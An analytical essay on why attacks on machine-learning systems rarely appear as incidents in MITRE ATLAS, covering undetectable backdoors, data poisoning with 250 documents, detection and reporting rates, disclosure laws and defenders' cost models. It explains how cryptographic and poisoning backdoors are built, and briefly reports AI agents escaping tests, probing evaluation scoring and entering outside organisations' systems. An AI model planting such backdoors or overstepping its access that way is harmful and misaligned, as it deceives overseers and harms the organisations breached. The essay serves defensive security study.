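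Requiring a step specific to machine learning would remove Clearview from the catalogue, along with real attacks such as LAMEHUG, in which the adversary used a language model against ordinary computers. MITRE has reason to keep such cases because defenders who run AI systems still need to secure their repositories.

MITRE could avoid many of these arguments by recording intent, permission and harm in separate fields and letting readers combine them. The Clearview entry would then show an uninvited researcher, a live system and no known harm, which is more informative than labelling it an incident or an exercise.

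The 2026 tests would still be difficult to label, because it isn't obvious whose intent should count. The people at OpenAI and Anthropic didn't mean to break into anything. METR judged that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored, which is neither a criminal's motive nor a researcher's. The same question affects maturity, because a technique becomes Realized when a threat actor uses it, and it's unclear from MITRE's definition whether an AI agent that escapes from a test is a threat actor. If such an agent isn't one, a technique could stay at Demonstrated even after agents had used it to break into a real company.

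## What if an attack leaves no trace?

MITRE can rate a technique as Realized only if somebody notices an adversary using it and makes the case public. A technique may therefore stay at Demonstrated because adversaries don't use it, or because victims can't tell when they do. The more plausible explanation depends partly on what victims of that type of attack can see.

### What the victim sees

Evasion looks like an ordinary error. Every malware detector misses some harmful files, and a file that a criminal has altered to get past it looks like any other miss. The detector's owner may find the file later because of the damage it does, but still has to work out whether the criminal targeted the model or got lucky. In the Shanghai tax fraud, the evasion would have appeared in the records as a successful face check, like an honest taxpayer's.

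Model extraction looks like heavy use because the attacker sends the kind of requests that a paying customer sends. The attacker then trains the copy on other computers, where the victim can't see it, and the victim still has the original model. In the Claude case, only the links between accounts revealed the copying.

Poisoning can lie dormant. Tay's new behaviour was obvious within a day because the chatbot posted in public. A patient attacker would instead plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The model then passes any test that doesn't include the trigger.

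Prompt injection should leave the best evidence, because the attacker's instructions are text in the model's input. An investigator can find them if the company stored all of that input. If it stored only the questions and answers, the false bank details in Zenity's Copilot demonstration would look like an ordinary mistake by the assistant.

An attack can escape detection because the victim has no record of it, because the victim mistakes its effects for a fault, or because no feasible test would reveal it. Better logging helps with missing records, and better investigation catches more of the attacks that look like faults, but neither helps when there is no feasible test.

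### Missing records and mistaken faults

In 2020 most organisations probably lacked the records that would show an attack on their models. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of machine-learning models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Microsoft cited this survey when it launched the original matrix. The researchers concluded that machine-learning systems were "illegible" to security analysts. Ordinary computers log events such as a new program starting, and analysts search those logs for anything odd, but models had no equivalent. One interviewee called attacks on the organisation's models an "unknown unknown".

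The survey's best-known figure, that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models, should be 22 of 25. The higher figure is in the paper's introduction and seems to count three government organisations as lacking tools. The findings leave those three out because they didn't give a satisfactory answer. The corrected figure is still 88%, and the average company may have been worse off, since the sample included ten cybersecurity organisations and no start-ups.

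These interviews are now old, and some companies monitor their systems much more closely. Anthropic traced the copying of Claude, and Amazon found the malicious code in its programming assistant within a week. But attackers exploited exposed Ray clusters for months before researchers reported it. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, write that many attacks on AI systems still go unreported or come to light only after deployment, and that opaque models make incidents harder to investigate. Their claim about unreported attacks is a judgement, not a measured detection rate. Individual detections can't supply a rate either, because companies can't announce attacks they missed.

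Even a log that shows an attack may not make anyone suspicious, because companies expect models to make mistakes. One engineer who spoke to Siva Kumar and colleagues didn't expect any system to be immune from spoofing, but needed to know what performance and kinds of failure to expect. Without that knowledge, it is hard to tell an unusual error from a normal one.

An investigator can still look for patterns in the errors. Ordinary errors should sometimes help a customer and sometimes hurt them, so a run of errors that all favour the same few accounts suggests an attack. An investigator can also mistake something harmless for an attack, as MITRE may have done in the VirusTotal case.

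### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a dishonest company can train a model for a client and leave a backdoor that the client has no feasible way of finding. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on data it has held back, but the company has kept a secret key. The company uses the key to tell applicants who pay it how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

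Formally, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a model and also produces the secret key. The other takes an input and the key, and returns a slightly altered input for which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish models trained this way from models trained honestly. For a test A that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, this means:

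|Pr[A(honest model) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

Here n is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. The right-hand side shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If n is large enough, the client learns essentially nothing from such a test about whether the model has a backdoor.

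The strength of this guarantee depends on the tester's access. With query (black-box) access, the tester can send inputs to the model and see its answers. With full (white-box) access, the tester also gets the model's structure and weights.

The construction works with any model that the client can only query. The company adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered model behaves differently. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. A client who can inspect the model's internals, however, may find the added component.

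For full access, the proof covers only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. The honest procedure for one of them picks the first layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. The dishonest company does the same with the correct data, but draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a hidden periodic pattern. Adding the key to an input then flips the model's decision. Telling these weights from truly random ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible even for quantum computers. The other construction relies on a different problem that is presumed to be hard, finding a hidden cluster in a large random graph.

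The full-access proof didn't directly apply to most networks in use, which have many layers, all of them trained. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out another weakness: in the lattice construction, someone without the key can efficiently do better than someone using the backdoor, so the secret gives its owner no real advantage.

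Later constructions cover more realistic models:

- Bogdanov and colleagues plant a backdoor in deep networks that even unlimited computing power can't reliably detect. The first layer has to be a fixed random matrix, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The backdoor lets its owner make two quite different inputs produce almost the same output.
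- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, alter image classifiers that somebody else has already trained, including common designs. On one standard set of small images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Across all their experiments, three existing detection methods did little better than guessing.
- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models. It relies on a cryptographic method for scrambling programs that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.

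The image-classifier result comes closest to a practical threat, because companies often download models from public sites. But the proof compares the backdoored model with a version of the original that has random noise added by the attacker, rather than with the original itself. The backdoored models also lost roughly 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, which a buyer might notice if they knew the original's accuracy.

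All this is laboratory work and would support a rating of Feasible in ATLAS. "Undetectable" also means only that the attack can't be detected in the model. The bank in the example might notice that certain borrowers default unusually often, or one of them might talk to the police.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client who can't find a backdoor may still be able to remove it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

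Their method builds on an old way of correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add numbers modulo n (so that they wrap around, as on a clock) but give wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels out u. Each attempt uses the program three times, so it fails at most about 45% of the time, and the most common answer over many attempts is almost certainly right. An attacker who had corrupted the answer for the specific pair x and y would gain nothing, because the user almost never enters that pair.

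The same approach can clean a model's answers if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. It's hard to see what that pattern would be for photographs of stop signs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also call their results preliminary.

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This works only if the client knows roughly how much the attacker needs to change an input. The 2024 paper rejects noise as a defence against deliberate backdoors, because an attacker can corrupt the answers for every input near the target.

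A client could also supply the random numbers for training and demand a mathematical proof that the company used them correctly. That would stop the full-access attack of 2022, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The method also requires a client who already knows how to train the model and is buying only computing power.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

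An outsider who can only add documents to the training data has much less control than a dishonest trainer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues thought backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, but developers still have to look for them, and an outsider may need surprisingly few documents to plant one.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this by training 72 language models from scratch (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and larger models got proportionally more data. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that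 the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made large models harder to attack.

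The result concerns planting a backdoor, but an attacker also needs the backdoor to last. In a related experiment, the backdoor slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted this way survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant, and they say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. Producing gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than, say, sending out a company's files. In separate experiments, they added poisoned examples during later training and made models comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, but this attack requires access to a smaller, more closely controlled dataset.

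A poisoned model doesn't have the cryptographic protection of the 2022 backdoors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of poisoned examples. If those examples can teach a model the rule for recognising a trigger, a defender with full access and as many labelled examples can learn the rule in the same way. The proof doesn't cover noticing that a backdoor exists, and a developer who suspects nothing has no examples of the trigger to learn from.

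ATLAS lists Insert Backdoor Trigger as only Demonstrated, which suggests that the catalogue has no incident in which someone poisoned training data like this with hostile intent. But *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports deliberate poisoning of a cruder kind. Opponents of AI run services that feed false text and faulty code to the programs that collect training data from the web. Others run "tarpits", which trap those programs in endless generated pages.

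The team found 564 distinct documents from three of these sources in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. One tarpit page had also reached FineWeb, a published training dataset. Developers' filters may not stop this material. About two-thirds of the code samples from one poisoning service contained false facts or errors, yet 93.6% of its samples passed a public filter, compared with 95.0% of real code.

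This is a recorded case of hostile use, but Zhang and colleagues traced the documents only to training data, not to a change in any model. The number 564 shouldn't be compared with the 250 in the other study, because these services spread errors or waste collectors' time rather than teach a model a secret trigger. The researchers knew where to look because people had disclosed the addresses on Reddit, which someone planting a real backdoor would not do.

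*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) considers a route that would be harder to trace, in which attackers insert text into other people's web pages. It introduces a way to measure how much of that text survives collection and filtering. Developers could use these measurements to judge their exposure without waiting for an incident.

### How many public cases should we expect?

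We can use a simple model to judge what a lack of public cases implies about how often a technique is used. Suppose that adversaries use the technique L times a year, victims detect a share d of the attacks (the detection rate), and a share r of the detected attacks become public (the reporting rate). The expected number of public cases per year is then L·d·r. If the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no public case in a year is about exp(−L·d·r).

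The table applies this to two techniques. All the inputs are invented.

| | Hard to notice | Easy to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year (L) | 1,000 | 50 |
| Detection rate (d) | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| Reporting rate (r) | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Expected public cases (L·d·r) | 0.5 | 6 |
| Chance of no public case | 61% | 0.25% |
| Uses per year that would leave a 5% chance of no case | About 6,000 | About 25 |

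Adversaries use the technique in the first column 20 times as often as the other, but it produces a twelfth as many public cases. Ranking the two by their number of public cases would put them in the wrong order.

The last row shows that if no incidents are reported in a year, adversaries are probably using a technique fewer than 25 times a year, provided that victims usually notice it and a fair share of them report it. They could be using the technique that victims rarely notice thousands of times without any incident being reported.

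A year with no public case is stronger evidence that nobody uses a technique when its use is easy to notice. Suppose a security analyst initially thinks it equally likely that adversaries never use a technique and that they use it as often as in the table. After a year with no public case, the analyst's probability that nobody uses it rises to 99.8% for the technique that is easy to notice, but only to 62% for the one that is harder to notice. If the detection rate were zero, the probability would stay at 50%.

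This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose that every victim of the hard-to-notice technique relies on the same monitoring product, and that the product has a 1% chance of detecting the attack. Then either all the victims notice or none do. The expected number of public cases is still 0.5, but the chance of seeing none rises from 61% to 99%. Many companies share suppliers, so a lack of public cases may be weaker evidence than the simple formula suggests.

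Nobody knows the real values of d and r for attacks on machine learning. They probably differ between techniques, which complicates any comparison within ATLAS. Victims may notice ordinary intrusions more often than attacks on AI systems, which would partly explain why a larger share of Enterprise techniques are Realized.

### Could this excuse any speculative entry?

A sceptic might say that this reasoning protects every entry from criticism, because anyone could imagine an attack, call it undetectable, and dismiss the lack of incidents.

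But in the calculation above, a year without cases either raises the probability that nobody uses the technique or leaves it unchanged, so an entry needs positive evidence from another source. A red-team exercise can provide it. Testers who plant a backdoor know that it is there, hold the trigger and can show that it works. They can also record what access they needed, at what stage they acted and what the model did. This evidence is enough to classify the technique, even if no victim could ever observe an adversary using it, but it provides no estimate of L.

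A company can also test whether an attack is hard to notice by having its red team carry it out without warning the staff who monitor the system, then counting how many attempts they notice. If the staff catch 60 out of 100, the lack of public incidents becomes some evidence that attackers rarely use the technique, unless victims are keeping quiet. The result would apply mainly to companies with similar monitoring, and a company that runs such tests is probably better at detection than most.

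The sceptic is right that once a catalogue includes an attack that is nearly impossible to detect, no number of years without a reported case can show that adversaries aren't using it. A defender can still assess the threat by asking what the attacker would need. The full-access backdoor of 2022 requires an adversary who controls the random numbers used in training, so a company that trains its own models and generates those numbers securely can set it aside without knowing how often anyone has tried it.

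## Why do victims keep known attacks to themselves, and do reporting schemes help?

According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), organisations rarely share what they learn about attacks on AI with other companies, suppliers, users or governments.

Ordinary security breaches give a rough idea of how much goes unreported. According to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 81% of businesses informed their directors or trustees after a breach, but only 40% reported their most disruptive breach to anyone outside the business. Some of those reports may have gone only to a bank or the police, so the share of ordinary breaches that becomes public is probably well below 40%. Attacks on models seem unlikely to become public more often.

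### Reputation, liability and secrecy

A company that publishes an attack on its own system bears all of the embarrassment, while its competitors also learn from the attack. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) calls this a collective action problem because every developer would gain if all of them shared incidents, but none wants to go first, especially if it can't trust the others to follow. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) makes the same point about the harm to the company that discloses, and mentions Microsoft's public analysis of what went wrong with its chatbot Tay as an exception. But Tay had failed publicly on Twitter, so Microsoft couldn't have kept the failure secret.

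Legal risk gives companies another reason to delay reporting an attack. After an attack on a model, it may be unclear whether the fault lies with the company that trained it, the one that supplied the data or the one that deployed it. Until that is clear, cautious lawyers will advise all three to say little.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to reporting attacks on models than to reporting bugs in ordinary software. Someone who finds a bug can usually demonstrate it with the relevant piece of code, but the victim of an attack on a model may have to share the model or its data, which can be a trade secret, contain personal information, or both. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) also raises the concern that somebody might attack a company just to force it to reveal secrets in the incident report, but gives no example of this happening.

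Victims may also fear imitators, and here the difference between code and models matters most.

### Why ordinary disclosure fits models badly

When a researcher or a victim finds a flaw in ordinary software, the usual procedure is:

1. The finder tells the software's maker in private.
2. The maker gets an agreed period to fix the flaw.
3. The flaw becomes public, normally with a CVE number, and users install the fix.

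Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Mind the Gap*, argue that this procedure breaks down for attacks on AI.

Step 1 assumes that the finder knows who the maker is. A company may have downloaded a model from one organisation, trained it further on data from another and built it into a product with software from a third. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that 48% used other people's models and trained them further. If the finished model misbehaves, the cause could be in the weights, the data or the code, and Bieringer and colleagues think it may be impossible to prove which. Inside a company, the AI team and the security team can each assume that the other is responsible. Many companies also have no procedure to follow. IFF Research (2025), which surveyed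 businesses for the UK government, found that nearly half had no AI-specific security practices.

Step 2 assumes that the maker can fix the flaw. Developers can make a model harder to fool, but for large models they have no reliable way to stop evasion altogether. Publishing the details in step 3 then helps copycat attackers but gives users no patch to install.

The number of possible attacks also makes reporting difficult. A CVE normally describes one flaw, and handling it can take engineers, security staff, lawyers and press officers. An attacker can produce thousands of different inputs that fool the same model, and no company could handle each one this way. The company would also learn little from recording again that its classifier can make mistakes. Bieringer and colleagues therefore want reports to concentrate on which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, the information that ATLAS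 most lacks.

They make three main proposals:

- A victim that can't share its model could work out the underlying cause and reproduce the attack on a public model, so that others can test their own.
- Companies could collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, which would spread the cost and give suppliers time to prepare.
- An independent body could receive the reports, check them and publish only what is safe to publish.

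Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal to reproduce attacks works only if the victim has correctly identified the cause, which the victim often can't do.

They also go too far in saying that attempts to adapt existing procedures are "doomed to fail". Pustozerova and colleagues list several flaws in AI agents that received CVE numbers, including one in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and one in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. A flaw in Proofpoint's email filter got one in 2019. In each case a single company controlled the product and could change it, even if it couldn't make the underlying model immune. Ordinary disclosure seems to work tolerably for products like these. It works much less well for problems like the altered logos on phishing pages, because the next criminal can alter the logo differently.

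### What 139 practitioners said

Researchers can learn about some of these unreported attacks by surveying people anonymously. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning, in organisations from at least 26 countries. They asked whether participants had ever experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. Eight of those 24 reported more than four circumventions.

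The descriptions that the participants added are less alarming:

| What the 24 described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| No description, or one too vague to classify | 9 |

Five of the 139, or 3.6%, described attacks on machine learning. Even that count includes doubtful cases. Two of the three evasion reports concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. One of the poisoning reports said only that somebody had retrained systems to give false outputs. The two clearest cases were job applicants who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances, and paid data labellers who stalled or sabotaged their work because they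 feared that automation would replace them.

The sabotage case is the best argument for anonymous surveys. The attackers were a business partner's employees, and they were not motivated by fraud or spying. A company would probably not disclose such an attack under its own name, and a red team would be unlikely to think of it.

The survey may also have missed attacks. In answer to a different question, one participant described users who tested comments to learn what would trigger a spam filter and then shared the results. That sounds like preparation for evasion, but it isn't among the five. Up to 35 participants were academics without industry experience, who had less opportunity to encounter attacks. One person the researchers approached refused to take part because of confidentiality. Participants also couldn't report attacks they hadn't noticed.

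The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and online communities, so the sample wasn't random. Even in a random sample, five cases out of 139 would be compatible with a true share between about 1.5% and 8%. The question also didn't specify a time period, so the answers can't give a yearly rate. The survey does show that practitioners knew of attacks on machine learning and would describe them anonymously, but ten of the 15 descriptions clear enough to classify were probably of something other than such attacks.

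In the 2023 survey, 271 practitioners rated how likely they were to notice an attack on a scale from 1 to 100. Their answers clustered around 50 with a wide spread, so practitioners apparently don't know what share of attacks they detect. The researchers concluded that the answers contained too little information to use.

That survey does support another explanation for the shortage of cases: many attackers can't reach the models. A quarter of the participants gave outsiders no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. Only 6.6% said their training data was public, although many more used some data from public sources. Some of the silence may therefore be because there was no attack to report.

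### Who reports, and who checks?

Several organisations collect reports of attacks, but they differ a lot in what they can learn. MITRE's AI Incident Sharing is designed most directly to overcome victims' reluctance. Organisations submit incidents to MITRE, which shares anonymised information with other participants. Bieringer and colleagues consider it the only such initiative focused on AI security. The others in the table rely on public material or on what companies choose to publish.

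| Channel | Who reports | What others see | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Organisations that know of an attack | Anonymised information, shared with participants | Very little, because the victim's identity is hidden |
| AI Incident Database | Journalists, users and researchers | A public account with its sources | The sources, but usually not the attack itself |
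| AVID | Contributors who draw on research and news | A public, structured entry | The sources, and links to other databases |
| AI laboratories' threat reports | The company whose models somebody attacked or misused | What the company chooses to publish | Little, unless another organisation saw the same attack |

Victims will say more about an attack if nobody can identify them, but anonymity makes their reports harder to verify because readers can't look for a second account. This is a good reason to have an independent body that knows the victim's identity and could check a report before removing the name.

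The AI Incident Database is large but has a different purpose. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' policies on reporting flaws, extracted 1,130 incidents from the database up to December 2024. Many of them concern harms such as discrimination and misinformation, which can occur without an attacker. Searching the database for attacks on models therefore returns mostly other kinds of incidents, as Foundjem and colleagues found when they compared it with ATLAS.

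Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections, using figures from June 2025. Only three contained entries that other people could reproduce, and the same three accepted submissions directly from users. One of them, huntr, is a bug bounty platform, which pays people for finding flaws. Paying for reports produces detailed ones, but they come mainly from people looking for weaknesses rather than from victims, so it would add what ATLAS calls exercises faster than what it calls incidents.

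Threat reports from AI laboratories, such as Anthropic's report on the copying of Claude, can cover attacks that no journalist could discover. But a laboratory is more likely to publish when the story reflects well on it, for instance because it caught the attackers, than when it noticed the attack too late.

### Which attacks must companies report?

The law can compel companies to report if they won't do so voluntarily. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are particularly relevant in December 2026. The AI Act has two separate reporting duties.

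| Law | What companies must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Within 15 days of becoming aware, 10 if someone died, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones | The AI Office | Without undue delay |
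| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models, which developers train with very large amounts of computing power | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, within 24 hours to a suitable authority |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, but only from 1 January 2027 |

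Under the EU and Californian laws, the duty to report depends mostly on the harm that follows an attack, and evasion, poisoning, extraction and prompt injection do not trigger it by themselves. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that if an attacker takes over a company's agent, the company need not report the takeover under Article 73 unless such harm results.

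Article 73 also may not produce many reports soon. It has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for some high-risk systems until December 2027 and for others until August 2028.

For general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines that Article 55 leaves open. Developers that sign it agree to send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring reports of an attack itself.

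SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines the term narrowly. Stealing or altering a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also includes catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The copying of Claude through millions of queries would not count, because the attackers did not steal or alter the weights and nobody was hurt.

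Little of this will reach a public catalogue directly. Under Article 73, companies report to authorities, not the public. California keeps individual reports confidential and is to publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. These summaries might still help ATLAS if they described how the attacks worked rather than only counting incidents.

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have an older duty to tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared companies' filings with 1,901 AI incidents of all kinds, most of which were not attacks. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. The disclosure rate was higher, at 67%, for system failures, a category that includes attacks.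 But a company can disclose a type of risk in one general sentence about its AI, and companies reported fewer than 2% of the actual incidents in their filings.

The history of cybersecurity disclosure suggests that companies can comply without revealing much. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that after the American regulator issued guidance on cybersecurity risks in 2011, companies began to mention those risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. The warnings therefore became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach.

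Mandatory reporting has worked better in other industries. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. European aviation rules combine compulsory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details and protect people who report from punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. The comparison gives some hope that victims would report attacks, but not that they would notice them, because a poisoned model can pass every test and is easier to overlook than an injured miner.

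Companies may also delete the records of an attack before they discover it. The AI Act requires them to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who gradually corrupts an agent might go undetected for longer than that, leaving the company with a duty to report an attack it could no longer reconstruct.

### Two disclosures that took months

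In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test in May, and the incident was confirmed in September.

In both cases AI systems reached external organisations, so these weren't attacks on models, and people dispute whether such events count as incidents. They still help measure delay, because we know roughly when each stage happened.

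In the Medicare case, the government learned of the event 72 to 101 days after it happened, depending on which day in June it occurred. At least a month passed before August, when OpenAI is known to have been aware of it, and the government was told 10 to 40 days after that. Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay, while a reporting deadline could have affected only the second. A 72-hour limit would have led to a report at least a week earlier, but only if the law had covered the event. SB 53 probably didn't, because no death or injury was reported.

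For Gemini, the two dates are at least three months apart, but they don't show how much of that time passed before anyone noticed. A deadline would have helped a great deal if Google noticed in May, but would have made almost no difference if it noticed in September.

### Estimating the attacks on neither list

Given two lists of attacks, we can estimate how many attacks are on neither list with the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

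Suppose that one list has 30 attacks, another has 40, and 10 attacks are on both. (These numbers are invented.) The first list contains 10 of the 40 attacks on the second, or a quarter. If it also contains a quarter of all attacks, the total is:

30 × 40 / 10 = 120

Together the lists name 60 different attacks, so another 60 are on neither. With overlaps this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. Even if the method is otherwise right, a rough 95% range for the total would be about 70 to 160.

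The calculation works only if being on one list makes an attack neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Real lists violate this, mainly because they copy each other. AVID includes case studies from ATLAS, for example, and most of the nine collections that Bieringer and colleagues compared draw on research papers and news reports. Lists therefore tend to include the same famous attacks and miss the same obscure ones. If copying raised the overlap in the example from 10 attacks to 20, the estimated total would fall to 60. Since the two lists would contain 50 attacks between them, a reader would conclude that only 10 were missing.

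Other problems push the estimate up. If one list concentrates on research and the other on crime, they will share few entries even if each is nearly complete in its own field. The people comparing them may also fail to recognise the same attack under two names. If they matched only 6 of the 10 shared attacks, the estimate would rise to 200. This difficulty arises in practice, as Allmendinger and colleagues had to merge duplicate records from three databases before they could count incidents.

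Copying is probably the larger problem for existing catalogues because they share so many sources, so an estimate based on two of them is more likely to be too low than too high. A list of confidential reports from victims would be better to compare with ATLAS than another database of news stories, provided that someone both sides trust could match the entries.

Even with two independent lists, the method can estimate only the number of attacks that had some chance of being listed. An attack has no such chance if the victim never notices it or never tells anyone. The method can therefore account for attacks that the lists happened to miss, but not for those whose detection or reporting rate in the earlier model is zero. If adversaries had carried out 500 more attacks that left no trace, both lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 120.

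## How should a defender use a catalogue built from both?

Defenders use a catalogue such as ATLAS for three jobs, which need different evidence:

- To list what could go wrong, a defender needs to know only that an attack is possible on a similar system. An exercise is enough.
- To decide what to fix first, a defender needs to know how often adversaries try the attack, what a success costs and what the fix costs. Exercises say nothing about frequency, and incidents say little.
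- To test whether anyone would notice an attack, a defender needs the steps in enough detail to repeat them. It hardly matters who carried them out originally.

### Listing what could go wrong

A team designing an AI product can go through the ATLAS techniques and ask whether each could be used against the product. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) suggests ATLAS for this because it has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or treat the exercise as box-ticking. The community behind the AI assistant OpenClaw (formerly ClawdBot) has published its *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which covers the software that runs the agent, its connections to chat services such as WhatsApp, and ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons called skills.

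I would include even techniques that MITRE rates only Feasible, because a team that leaves out a real attack may never build a defence against it, while listing one nobody will ever try wastes only a few minutes of a meeting. A team that finds the list too long can shorten it by system type, since MITRE records which types each technique applies to. For example, a company without AI agents can skip the techniques that affect only agents, whatever the evidence for them.

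### What should a company fix first?

Fixes cost money, so frequency matters much more here. Raff and colleagues show this with their cost model, which compares an ordinary machine-learning model with a robust one (one that is harder to fool). It uses five quantities:

- A is the accuracy of the ordinary model on ordinary inputs.
- p is the share of all inputs that are attacks.
- c_n is the cost of an ordinary error.
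- c_a is the cost of an error that an attacker causes.
- z is the accuracy the company gives up by choosing the robust model.

In their equation, every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets ordinary inputs wrong. The expected cost per input is then:

Ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p

Robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z)

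Setting the two equal and cancelling what they share gives:

c_a·p(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what it costs in extra ordinary errors. Solving for z gives the most accuracy worth giving up:

z = c_a·p·A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a·p)

This derivation starts from the paper's first equation because the simplified one seems to be missing a factor of z. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, z = p·A. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth choosing.

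But attacks can cost far more than ordinary errors. An honest borrower who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. The table gives the break-even loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for an ordinary model with 95% accuracy.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Both errors cost the same | An attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 48 |
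| 0.1% | 0.095 | 8.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.9 |

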